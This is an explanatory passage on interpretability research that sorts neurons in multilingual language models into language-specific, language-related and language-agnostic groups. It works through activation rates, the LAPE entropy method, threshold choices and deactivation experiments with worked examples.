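# How neurons in language models are sorted into language-specific, language-related and language-agnostic

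## Neurons, activation rates and thresholds

Language neurons are units in a multilingual language model whose activity depends on the language of the text. Such a model uses one set of weights for dozens of languages, and researchers sort its neurons by language to find out how much of the model those languages share. A language-specific neuron is strongly active for only one of the tested languages, a language-related neuron for several but not all of them, and a language-agnostic neuron for all of them.

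Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) added the language-related category in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* because the older division into specific and general neurons left out those that several languages share. They keep the name "general" for language-agnostic neurons. All three definitions use the phrase "strongly active", whose meaning depends on what is measured in a neuron, on which tokens, and what threshold is chosen.

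### What one neuron does

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and then the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a prediction of the next token.

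Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights of a standard transformer, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who also gave the most convenient way of picturing them. In the original design a layer consists of two matrices with a simple function *f* between them. One can break the whole thing up into neurons, each with an input vector **k** and an output vector **v**. For a token vector **x**, one neuron's contribution is

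*f*(**x** · **k**) **v**

The product **x** · **k** is a number that grows as the token's vector points more closely in the direction of **k**. The neuron applies the nonlinear function *f* to this number, and the result sets how much of **v** is added to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count about 352,000 neurons across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

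In earlier models *f* was often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is inactive when its value is zero and adds nothing to the stream; above zero, it is active and adds some amount of its output vector. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, could therefore study OPT, a family of ReLU models, by recording only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input to a smaller ReLU model activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

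### Gated layers and the above-zero test

Llama and Mistral, the models in most of the work on language neurons, have a different kind of feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out layers with a third matrix, which gives every neuron two input vectors where it used to have one. The first, **g**, produces the gate. The second, **w**, produces a plain multiplier with no bending function:

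gate activation: *a* = SiLU(**x** · **g**)

second factor: *u* = **x** · **w**

contribution to the stream: *a* × *u* × **v**

These layers predicted text slightly better than the old ones at the same size. Shazeer had no explanation to offer and credited "divine benevolence".

SiLU, the sigmoid-weighted linear unit, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid: SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Like ReLU, it is nearly *z* for large positive *z* and nearly zero for large negative *z*, but it dips below zero in between. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives its minimum as about −0.28, at a *z* of about −1.28. GELU, the function in the gates of Google's Gemma models, also lets small negative values through. It multiplies *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. *Gaussian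 Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes this as weighting an input by its value, rather than gating it by its sign as ReLU does.

Tang and colleagues apply the test used for ReLU layers to gated layers. They count a neuron as active on a token when its gate activation *a* is above zero, citing a 2010 paper about ReLU. Zhang and colleagues do the same. The test is clear and takes little compute, but in a gated layer it no longer separates neurons that write to the residual stream from neurons that do not. Suppose a neuron's gate input is −1.28 on one token and +0.25 on another, which gives gate activations of −0.28 and +0.14. The test counts the neuron as inactive on the first token and active on the second. But if the second factor is the same on both tokens, the neuron adds twice as much to the stream on the first token, with the opposite sign.

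The second factor complicates things further. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that *u* can be negative too, so a neuron with a wide-open gate may add its output vector on one token and subtract it on the next. What reaches the stream is the product *a* × *u*. Why not test that? *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives the counts. In Llama-3.1-8B, gates are above zero on about 25% of tokens, with layer averages from 16% to 48%. The product is above zero on 50% of tokens in every layer, to within a fraction of a percentage point, and it stays near one half whatever the language. An above-zero test on the product would be close to a coin toss. Researchers therefore measure the gate, where the sign varies with language, although the product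 is what acts on the rest of the model. (The same paper also has evidence that negative gate values carry information about language, which the test throws away.)

### From tokens to a rate

A neuron that comes on for one French token need not have anything to do with French. So researchers run the model over a large body of text in each language and record the neuron's activation rate, the share of tokens on which its gate activation is above zero:

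activation rate for language *k* = (tokens in *k* with *a* > 0) / (all tokens in *k*)

Papers usually call this the activation probability. In an invented example, a neuron's gate is above zero on 620 of 1,000 French tokens, 580 of 1,000 Spanish tokens and 90 of 1,000 Japanese tokens, so its rates are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.09. These rates measure only how often the gate is above zero, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 5.

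With 1,000 tokens, chance alone could shift a neuron's measured activation rate by a few hundredths. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, enough to make that error negligible. The choice of text can also affect the rate, and a larger sample does less to correct for this. Zhang and colleagues measured rates on worked answers to mathematics problems because they were studying reasoning, and a neuron's rate on French arithmetic may differ from its rate on French encyclopedia articles.

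*Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons without using activation rates. It gives the model ten translations of one sentence and looks only at the last token of each, where the model makes its prediction. A neuron is therefore either on or off for each language, and its type applies only to that sentence.

### Fixed and percentile thresholds

A neuron counts as strongly active for a language if its activation rate for that language exceeds an activity threshold, τ.

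A fixed threshold is a number that the researcher picks in advance. As a baseline, Tang and colleagues adapted one from Voita and colleagues, under which a neuron belongs to a language if it is active on more than 95% of that language's tokens. When they switched off the neurons selected this way, they found no clear tie to particular languages, perhaps because a neuron that is active on nearly every French token may also be active on nearly every token in other languages.

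LAPE, which ranks neurons by how unevenly their activation rates spread over the languages, uses a percentile threshold. It pools the rates of all neurons for all languages and sets τ at the value that 95% of them fall below. In LLaMA-2 70B, τ came to 0.515, so a neuron must be active on just over half of tokens to reach it, whereas the fixed rule requires activity on 95% of tokens.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) separates two uses of the percentile in LAPE. LAPE first removes every neuron whose activation rate stays below the percentile in all languages, then uses the percentile to decide which languages each remaining neuron belongs to. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adopts the first step for models that handle images as well as text, with cultures in place of languages. Zhang and colleagues adopt the second step, setting their threshold τ at the cutoff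 for the top 5% of all rates and counting the languages in which a neuron exceeds it.

A percentile threshold adapts to the model, which is useful when one model's gates open more often than another's, but it also makes τ a relative standard. With 352,000 neurons and seven languages, the pool holds nearly 2.5 million rates, and the percentile rule always places about 123,000 of them above τ, however the model works. A neuron can also gain or lose a language without any change in its own behaviour, if other rates in the pool change or the researcher adds an eighth language.

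### Reading a deactivation experiment

Activation rates show that a neuron's activity correlates with a language, but not whether the model depends on the neuron for that language. Researchers usually test this by deactivating the neuron. They set its value to zero while the model runs, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream, and measure what gets worse. Because one neuron in hundreds of thousands rarely matters much, they deactivate all the neurons assigned to a language at once.

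The results form a grid, with a row for each language whose neurons the researcher removed and a column for each language tested afterwards. The figures below are part of a grid that Tang and colleagues published for LLaMA-2 70B. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10, so lower scores mean more damage.

| Neurons removed | Chinese answers | French answers | Japanese answers |
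|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.76 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 1.84 |

The diagonal shows on-target damage, which is the loss in the language whose neurons were removed, and the other cells show off-target damage to other languages. If each neuron served only one language, all the losses would be on the diagonal. The lowest score in every column is on the diagonal, but removing the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 1.09 points, slightly more than the 1.02-point drop in Japanese, which suggests that some of these neurons work for both languages.

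In the control (the random row), removing randomly chosen neurons changed the scores by 0.03 to 0.26 points across the six languages in the full grid, sometimes upwards. The small drop in Japanese after removing the French neurons (2.86 to 2.76) is within that range, so it is not evidence that those neurons affect Japanese. The drop in French after removing the Chinese neurons is too large to dismiss.

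Most grids use a more mechanical score, either negative log-likelihood or perplexity. Negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, averaged over the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Higher is worse for both. If a deactivation halves the probability of every correct token, negative log-likelihood rises by 0.69 and perplexity doubles. Perplexity therefore rises by 5 points in a language that started at 5 and by 20 in one that started at 20. A grid of raw perplexity changes, like the main one in Tang and colleagues, thus makes the same proportional damage look larger in languages that the model predicts badly.

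Task accuracy is closer to what users care about, but it can combine different kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the number is right and the text is in the right language, so a lower score may mean that the model did the arithmetic worse, or that it did the arithmetic correctly but answered in English instead of the expected language.

Zero is also a debatable replacement value in a gated layer, where a neuron's value may seldom be exactly zero. The alternative is mean-patching, which substitutes the neuron's average value on the other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* applied both to the 442 neurons that LAPE assigns to Vietnamese in Llama-3.1-8B, and negative log-likelihood on Vietnamese rose by 0.41 with zeroing and by 0.92 with mean-patching. Since mean-patching shifts some neurons further than others, the paper also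 ran a stricter control for its own selection method. It patched random neurons from the same layers, shifting each as far, relative to its normal spread, as the selected neuron it stood in for. These random neurons produced about 1% of the damage that the selected neurons did, spread evenly over the languages.

### One neuron under three labels

A deactivation grid tests a whole group of neurons after they have been sorted, but each neuron's label still comes from its activation rates. That label can change even when the model doesn't. The invented neuron from earlier has rates of 0.62 for French, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.09 for Japanese. With τ at 0.515, it is strongly active for two of the three languages, which by the count alone makes it language-related. With τ at 0.60, it is specific to French. If τ stays at 0.515 but Japanese is left out of the test, the neuron is strongly active for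 every language tested and is therefore language-agnostic. A neuron's category thus depends on the chosen cut-off and languages as well as on what the neuron does, and the choice of texts and measure of activity can also affect it.

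## Two categories from entropy: the LAPE method of 2024

The first researchers to sort feed-forward neurons by language used two categories. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) expected a multilingual model to develop language-specific and language-agnostic neurons. They tested this on XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages, using Czech sentences and their English translations. They fed in each sentence piece by piece and, after each piece, listed the ten neurons with the highest values in each layer. They counted a neuron as shared if it made the list in both languages and as language-specific if it made the list in only one. For a sentence about Europol, for example, neuron 2149 in layer 1 made the list at some points in both versions, neurons 200 and 3942 only in Czech, and neuron 3424 only in English.

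Language was easiest to identify from neurons near the model's input and output, and Czech-specific neurons became rarer in the middle layers. But the test covered only two languages, so it could not distinguish neurons shared by some languages from neurons shared by all. A neuron was labeled if it appeared in the top ten even once, and the pattern across layers disappeared when Bhattacharya and Bojar listed the top 100 neurons instead. XGLM's training data also contained about 93 times as much English as Czech.

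Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a language detector. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged a neuron's value over the tokens of each text, and checked how well this average separated the texts in one language, such as French, from the other 2,500. Their score was average precision, which is 1 if every French text ranks above all the others and about 0.17 if the order is random. They called the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons French-specific. They also included the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, because a neuron whose value reliably drops on French text also carries information about French.

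Any two languages shared less than 5% of these neurons. In the smallest XGLM model, French and Chinese shared 93 of their 2,000 neurons, while French and Spanish shared 57. Two random sets of that size would share about 18. But the selection rule itself keeps the overlap low. A neuron with equally high values on French and Spanish texts scores only about 0.5 as a detector of either language, so the rule will tend to select neurons that separate one language cleanly instead.

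These neurons could change the language of the output. When Kojima and colleagues fixed all 2,000 at their median values for a language and had the small XGLM model generate text freely, the share of texts in that language rose from 9% to 88%, averaged over the six languages. In LLaMA-2 7B it rose only from 15% to 36%. Instructions in the prompt usually overrode the neurons. For example, if the prompt asked for a German translation, fixing another language's neurons changed almost nothing. The exception was Chinese. With the Chinese neurons fixed, LLaMA-2 7B answered 96% of requests for Japanese translations in Chinese.

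### From activation rates to entropy

LAPE, the method that Tang and colleagues introduced in the same year, became the usual way to find language-specific neurons. It starts from the activation rates described earlier. The rates are then divided by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1:

share of language *k* = (rate for *k*) / (sum of the rates for all languages)

The neuron's score is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

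LAPE = −Σ (share of *k*) × ln(share of *k*)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A neuron that is active for only one language has an entropy of 0. An equal split of activity between two languages gives ln 2, or about 0.69, and an equal split over five gives ln 5, or about 1.61, which is the maximum for five languages.

The table illustrates this with five invented neurons. Its last column lists the languages for which each neuron's rate exceeds 0.515, the activity threshold in LLaMA-2 70B.

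| Neuron | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy | Above 0.515 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.78 | Chinese |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.24 | French, Spanish |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.60 | all five |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.93 | Japanese |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | none |

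Neuron B's rates add up to 1.65, so French has a share of 0.42, Spanish 0.39 and each of the other three languages 0.06. French contributes 0.36 to the entropy, Spanish 0.37 and the other three 0.17 each, for a total of 1.24.

Small rates can account for much of a neuron's entropy. Neuron A is strongly active only for Chinese, but its four rates of 0.05 contribute 0.60 of its 0.78 nats of entropy. A neuron with rates of 0.60 for Chinese, 0.60 for Japanese and zero for every other language would have an entropy of 0.69, so LAPE would rank it as more language-specific than A. Entropy measures how concentrated the activity is, not how many languages the neuron is strongly active for.

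LAPE next keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy, 1% of the total in the original paper. Suppose the cutoff for these five neurons were 1.3 nats. A, B and D would be language-specific, and the activity threshold would then assign A to Chinese, B to French and Spanish, and D to Japanese. D would get only the Japanese label even though it is active on 48% of Chinese tokens and 52% of Japanese ones. Removing "the Japanese neurons" would therefore remove a neuron that is almost as active on Chinese text.

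### What normalising hides

C and E have almost the same entropy. C is active on most tokens in every language and E on one token in five, but dividing each neuron's rates by their sum removes this difference. C comes out as slightly more language-specific than E because its rates are less even.

For LAPE's own purpose this does no harm, since both neurons have far too high an entropy to be selected. It matters for the other category. Tang and colleagues suppose that a model also has language-agnostic regions, which hold general knowledge, but they give no test for them, so in practice LAPE yields one category and a remainder. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, read high entropy as the mark of a language-agnostic neuron. By that reading C and E are both language-agnostic, although E is inactive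 on 80% of tokens in every language. (The three-way scheme avoids this by counting the languages above the threshold: five for C, none for E.)

Without the activity threshold, LAPE's list would fill with neurons that hardly ever activate, because of the same loss of information. If all of neuron A's rates were a hundred times smaller, it would be active on fewer than one Chinese token in a hundred, but its entropy would still be 0.78. Such neurons are common. Kurz and colleagues sorted the neurons of Llama-3 8B by entropy and found that those with the lowest entropy also had the lowest activation rates.

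LAPE therefore applies the threshold before it ranks the neurons. But a neuron that responded only to one rare Chinese construction, and to nothing in any other language, would be completely language-specific, and LAPE would discard it because it is active on too few tokens. Kurz and colleagues found that low-entropy neurons tend to have large outputs despite their low activation rates, so some of the discarded neurons may have a meaningful effect when they activate.

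### What deactivation showed

Tang and colleagues deactivated the selected neurons, one language at a time, and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. In LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had deactivated. They found similar patterns in BLOOM, whose training data is more evenly spread across languages, and in OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

Besides random choice and the fixed 95% rule described earlier, they compared LAPE with two other ways of choosing 1% of the model:

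- A variant of LAPE used each neuron's average value in place of its activation rate. It did better than the fixed rule, but removing one language's neurons often hurt another language, as when the Indonesian neurons affected Spanish. A few tokens with very large values can dominate an average, which may be why the simple count of active tokens worked better.
- The other method looked at training. Tang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language, then selected the weights that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others. Removing these gave no clear pattern, though here they were zeroing individual weights, some of them in the attention part, so the comparison with neurons is loose.

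Removing one language's neurons seems to harm other languages more in GPT-4's grades of the 70B model's answers than in the perplexity results. The paper's description of the perplexity results, "negligible effects on others", would not fit these grades. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for Spanish answers by 1.50 points and for French answers by 1.62. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese by 0.96 points, French by 1.00 and Spanish by 1.02. Still, as in the part of the grid shown earlier, each language scores lowest when its own neurons are removed.

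Tang and colleagues deactivated the Chinese neurons that LAPE had found in LLaMA-2 70B, then asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from the top of Mount Everest. It gave much the same answer as it had with those neurons active, but in a jumble of Traditional Chinese characters and English phrases. One example is weak evidence, and later researchers questioned whether the model needs the neurons that LAPE finds.

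Tang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, raising the Indonesian neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to their average values on Indonesian text. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%, although the graded quality of the answers fell slightly.

The choice of 1% has no theoretical basis, so Tang and colleagues also varied the share of selected neurons from 0 to 10% and deactivated the French ones each time. As the share grew, perplexity rose sharply for French but little for the other languages, except Spanish. This is expected from the formula, because a looser cutoff admits neurons with higher entropy, and many of those that are strongly active for French will, like neuron B, also be active for Spanish.

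### How many languages a "specific" neuron serves

Tang and colleagues counted the neurons assigned to each language in LLaMA-2 70B:

| Language | Neurons | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 89.70% |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 0.13% |
| French | 6,082 | 0.16% |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 0.13% |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 0.08% |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 0.03% |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 0.10% |

These numbers add up to 34,527, but LAPE selected only about 23,000 neurons, or 1% of those in the model, so the average "language-specific" neuron is strongly active for 1.5 languages. If none were strongly active for more than two, half would be strongly active for two. Tang and colleagues define language-specific neurons as those that favour "one or two" languages, although the name suggests only one. They found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and suggest that this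 is because the two languages share characters.

They also concluded from their perplexity grids that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language, but their own counts do not support this. Neurons in the 7B model are assigned to an average of 1.4 languages each (about 5,000 assignments for 3,500 neurons), slightly fewer than in the 70B model.

English stands out with only 836 neurons. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Another possible explanation is that neurons active for English may also be active for the other languages, which would make their entropy too high for the method to select them. The low count would then mean that English shares most of its neurons, and we could infer little from it about how many neurons English uses. The other counts in the table are fairly even, but those in BLOOM are not. Indonesian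 has about 2,800 neurons there, Vietnamese about 550 and English about 450.

Most of the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 are near the two ends of the model, as in the two earlier studies. In the 70B version, the second of 80 layers accounts for almost 7,000 of the 34,527 assignments, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each, while many layers in between have around 100. Tang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the first layers turning each language into a common representation and the last ones turning it back into words. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of translated texts become more alike over the early layers and less alike again towards the end. But BLOOM has almost no language-specific neurons in its first 20 layers, and *Language Arithmetics*, which applied LAPE to newer models, also found them mostly in the later layers. Language-specific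 neurons therefore seem to concentrate near the input only in some models.

### How later users changed the cut-offs

Later users mostly kept the 95th percentile for the activity threshold and moved the entropy cut. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the lowest 5%. *Language Arithmetics* tries every whole percentage from 1 to 5 on 21 languages, and its counts for Llama-3.1-8B show how unevenly the categories grow:

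| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 3% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 116 | 151 |
| French | 269 | 988 | 1,786 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 3,723 | 5,687 |

Chinese has more language-specific neurons than Maltese at a 1% cut-off, but Maltese has more than twice as many as Chinese at 5%. The choice of cut-off may therefore determine which of two languages has more.

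Languages also share more neurons when a study includes more languages. The counts for all 21 languages at the 1% cut add up to about 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so if the 1% refers to all of them, each selected neuron is assigned to 2.2 languages on average, compared with 1.5 in the original study of seven languages. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, more than two thirds of each language's total. When a study includes several closely related languages, a neuron can be assigned to three or four languages and still have low entropy, because its activity is concentrated in a small fraction of the languages studied.

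A looser cutoff can still work better in practice. *Language Arithmetics* reports a test that asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in one language and tried to force an answer in another by switching off the first language's neurons and boosting the second's. This succeeded 42% of the time with the 1% of neurons lowest in entropy, and 55% with the lowest 5%. The best set of neurons for steering a model may therefore be larger and less specific than the best set for describing it.

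Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. The 95th percentile of activation rates was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, both a little above the 0.515 of LLaMA-2 70B. They call the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds" and changed the second threshold. Selecting the lowest 1% gives each language a different number of neurons, which makes deactivation results hard to compare, so they gave every language the same number, about 400 at the default settings. Equal numbers make the comparison fairer in that respect but less fair in another, because the set for a language with few selective neurons has to include less selective ones.

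In Llama 3.1, removing the neurons for C# or Java did not damage those languages much more than it damaged the others, probably because the two have so much in common with other programming languages. In CodeLlama, only English had neurons whose removal clearly hurt it more than it hurt the other languages. English-specific neurons are the hardest to find when English is compared with other human languages, but they were the easiest to find when it was compared with programming languages, which shows how much the label depends on the languages chosen for comparison.

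The amount of text has varied even more than the cut-offs. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, kept both of the original cut-offs for their 18 languages but measured the rates on 30,000 words per language, where Tang and colleagues had used 100 million tokens. Starting from Indonesian sentences, they could still shift three small models towards Japanese answers every time by raising the Japanese neurons to high values. Shifting the models towards Malay, which is very close to Indonesian and shares many of its neurons, worked 48% to 86% of the time. When they selected neurons using a different dataset with far fewer tokens, the effects became less clear, which they attribute to the lack of text.

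Nearly all these studies keep the rule that a neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which uses LAPE as a baseline for its steering method, states the rule explicitly because the results are sensitive to it.

The word "specific" has also remained in use, despite some reservations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to all of them, as long as its entropy is low. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses "language-associated" instead, and requires a dominant language as well as low entropy. Neuron A would easily meet that condition, but Neuron B, at 0.70 for French and 0.65 for Spanish, has no obvious place in a scheme with only two categories.

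## Three categories from counting languages above a threshold

Neuron B is strongly active for two of the five languages, French and Spanish, so it is neither language-specific nor general. Zhang and colleagues begin with a real neuron of this kind. Their bar chart of its activation rate in each language shows some bars above the activity threshold, drawn as a dashed line, and others below it. They argue that the older methods classify such neurons as either language-specific or general, which hides what a model shares among only some languages.

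To fix this, they count the languages in which a neuron's activation rate exceeds the threshold, and call the neuron language-specific only if the count is one.

The language-related category is large. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied the scheme to Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages. Selecting 1% of the neurons yields about 4,590, of which 1,814 were strongly active for one language (language-specific) and 2,716 for more than one (language-related). In the smaller SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 1,443 and 2,348. LAPE selects neurons by a similar score but calls both groups language-specific. Roughly three fifths of such neurons would not count as language-specific under the stricter definition.

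### Score, selection and count

The scheme starts from the same activation rates as LAPE. Zhang and colleagues measure these rates by feeding existing answers to the mathematics problems through the model token by token, a procedure called forced decoding, and recording the gates along the way. This keeps the text in the intended language even where the model would have switched to English if it had written its own answers.

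Each neuron then gets a score:

score = entropy − λ × (highest activation rate)

The entropy is calculated from the normalised rates, as in LAPE. The highest activation rate is the neuron's largest rate in any one language before normalising, and the balancing coefficient λ sets its weight. In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the entropy as a measure of language-specificity and the highest rate as a measure of "effectiveness", meaning how far the neuron takes part when the model solves tasks. The term "effectiveness" is generous, because an activation rate does not show whether the neuron's output helps.

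The second term restores some of the information that normalising removes. C and E have almost the same entropy, but with λ = 0.34 their scores are 1.29 and 1.54.

Zhang and colleagues select the neurons with the lowest scores, and for each of these they calculate the language count:

N = number of languages for which the activation rate exceeds τ

If *l* is the number of languages tested, the definitions are:

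- Language-specific: N = 1
- Language-related: N is greater than 1 but less than *l*
- Language-agnostic, or "general": N = *l*

Their experiments cover ten languages, so a language-related neuron can have any N from 2 to 9. The five invented neurons come out as follows, with τ at 0.5:

| Neuron | Entropy | Highest rate | Score, λ = 0.04 | Score, λ = 0.34 | N | Category by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
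| A | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1 | specific |
| B | 1.24 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 2 | related |
| C | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 5 | agnostic |
| D | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1 | specific |
| E | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0 | none |

B now has its own category. When Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to programming languages, they found a reason to separate neurons like A from neurons like B. The neurons that LAPE classified as language-specific were mainly in the bottom layers, but those exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the top layers.

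The count does not record which languages a neuron responds to. With ten languages there are 1,012 different sets of two to nine, and the scheme gives them all the same label. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports 2,716 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were strongly active for more than one language, and four sets account for about half of them: French and Spanish (467), Chinese and Japanese (407), Indonesian and Vietnamese (268), and Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese (187). Some of the sets make linguistic sense (French and Spanish are closely related, and Japanese uses Chinese characters), but Indonesian and Vietnamese belong to different families and share little beyond the Latin alphabet. A reader cannot tell from N = 2 alone whether a neuron's two languages have much in common.

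### How labels change with τ and the languages

The next table shows the five neurons' labels at three thresholds, and then at τ = 0.5 with only French and Spanish in the test.

| Neuron | τ = 0.45 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.68 | French and Spanish only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | specific | specific | specific | none |
| B | related | related | specific | agnostic |
| C | agnostic | agnostic | related | agnostic |
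| D | related | specific | none | none |
| E | none | none | none | none |

Raising τ can only lower a neuron's count or leave it unchanged, so its label can only change from agnostic to related, from related to specific, and from specific to none. Some labels hold over a much wider range of τ than others. B is language-related for any τ from 0.10 up to 0.65, and A is language-specific from 0.05 up to 0.80. D is language-specific only if τ is between 0.48 and 0.52. Below that range it is language-related, and above it D has no label.

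How much this matters in a real model depends on how many neurons resemble D. The percentile threshold was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, and a difference of that size would be enough to remove D's label. Reporting each neuron's range of τ along with its label would show which labels are fragile, and these ranges can be calculated from the rates already measured.

Changing the set of languages can also change a neuron's category. If only French and Spanish are tested, B becomes language-agnostic. A two-language test can't find any language-related neurons, because a neuron in that category must exceed the threshold for more than one language but not all of them.

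If a researcher keeps τ fixed and adds languages, a language-specific neuron becomes language-related if it is strongly active for any of the new ones, and a language-agnostic neuron becomes language-related if it is below the threshold for any of them. A language-related neuron stays in its category, because its count is already above 1 and cannot fall, and at least one language remains below the threshold. Setting aside the selection step, the number of language-related neurons can therefore only stay the same or grow as a study covers more languages. If a study of ten languages finds more of these neurons than a study of five, that does not show that the first study's model shares more neurons across languages.

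The results depend on which languages a study includes, as well as how many. Zhang and colleagues tested English, Chinese, Russian, German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Swahili, Thai and Bengali. French has a close relative in this list, Spanish, but Bengali and Thai have none. A neuron that responds to Bengali script might also respond to Assamese, which uses almost the same letters, but the test could only label it Bengali-specific. Neurons that respond to French are less likely to be labelled French-specific, since many of them are probably active for Spanish too. So if French has fewer language-specific neurons than Bengali, the choice of languages may be part of the reason. A similar problem probably explains why Kargaran and colleagues could not find neurons specific to C# or Java.

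### What a low score favours

The definitions depend only on N, but the selection depends mostly on entropy, and the two can conflict. A neuron that is equally active in N languages and silent in the others has a share of 1/N for each active language. Each share adds (1/N) × ln N to the entropy, so the total is ln N, which is 2.30 for ten languages. Selecting the lowest scores therefore favours neurons with a small N, even though the scheme is meant to find neurons that several languages share. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their formula.

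Real neurons are rarely silent, and a little background activity complicates the sorting. The table compares two kinds of neurons in a ten-language test. Those in the middle column are silent outside their N languages, while those in the last column have a rate of 0.7 in their N languages and 0.1 in the others.

| N | Entropy, silent elsewhere | Entropy, 0.1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.92 |
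| 2 | 0.69 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 2.18 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

With background activity, the neuron for two languages has a lower entropy than the neuron for one. The language-specific neuron's nine rates of 0.1 add up to more than its single rate of 0.7, so its activity looks quite evenly spread. A background of 0.1 is not unusually high, since gates in Llama-3.1-8B are above zero on about a quarter of tokens. Among neurons that are strongly active for only a few languages, the selection therefore mainly favors those with low activity in the other languages, and N matters less than the simple case suggests.

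N matters a great deal at the upper end of the range. With ten languages and τ at 0.5, a neuron above the threshold for nine of them has an entropy of at least about 2.14, which is 93% of the maximum. It gets that low only if its rates are as uneven as the threshold allows, with 1.0 for three languages, barely over 0.5 for six, and 0 for the tenth. A more ordinary neuron, with a rate of 0.6 in nine languages and 0.4 in the tenth, has an entropy of about 2.30. It meets the definition of language-related because it is strongly active for several but not all languages. But its entropy will hardly ever be among the lowest, so it gets no label under the scheme.

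Yet Zhang and colleagues report that the number of neurons with N = 9 rose by 171 after further training. Either their selection extends to scores of about 2.1, or some of their counts include neurons outside the selection.

### How much λ can change

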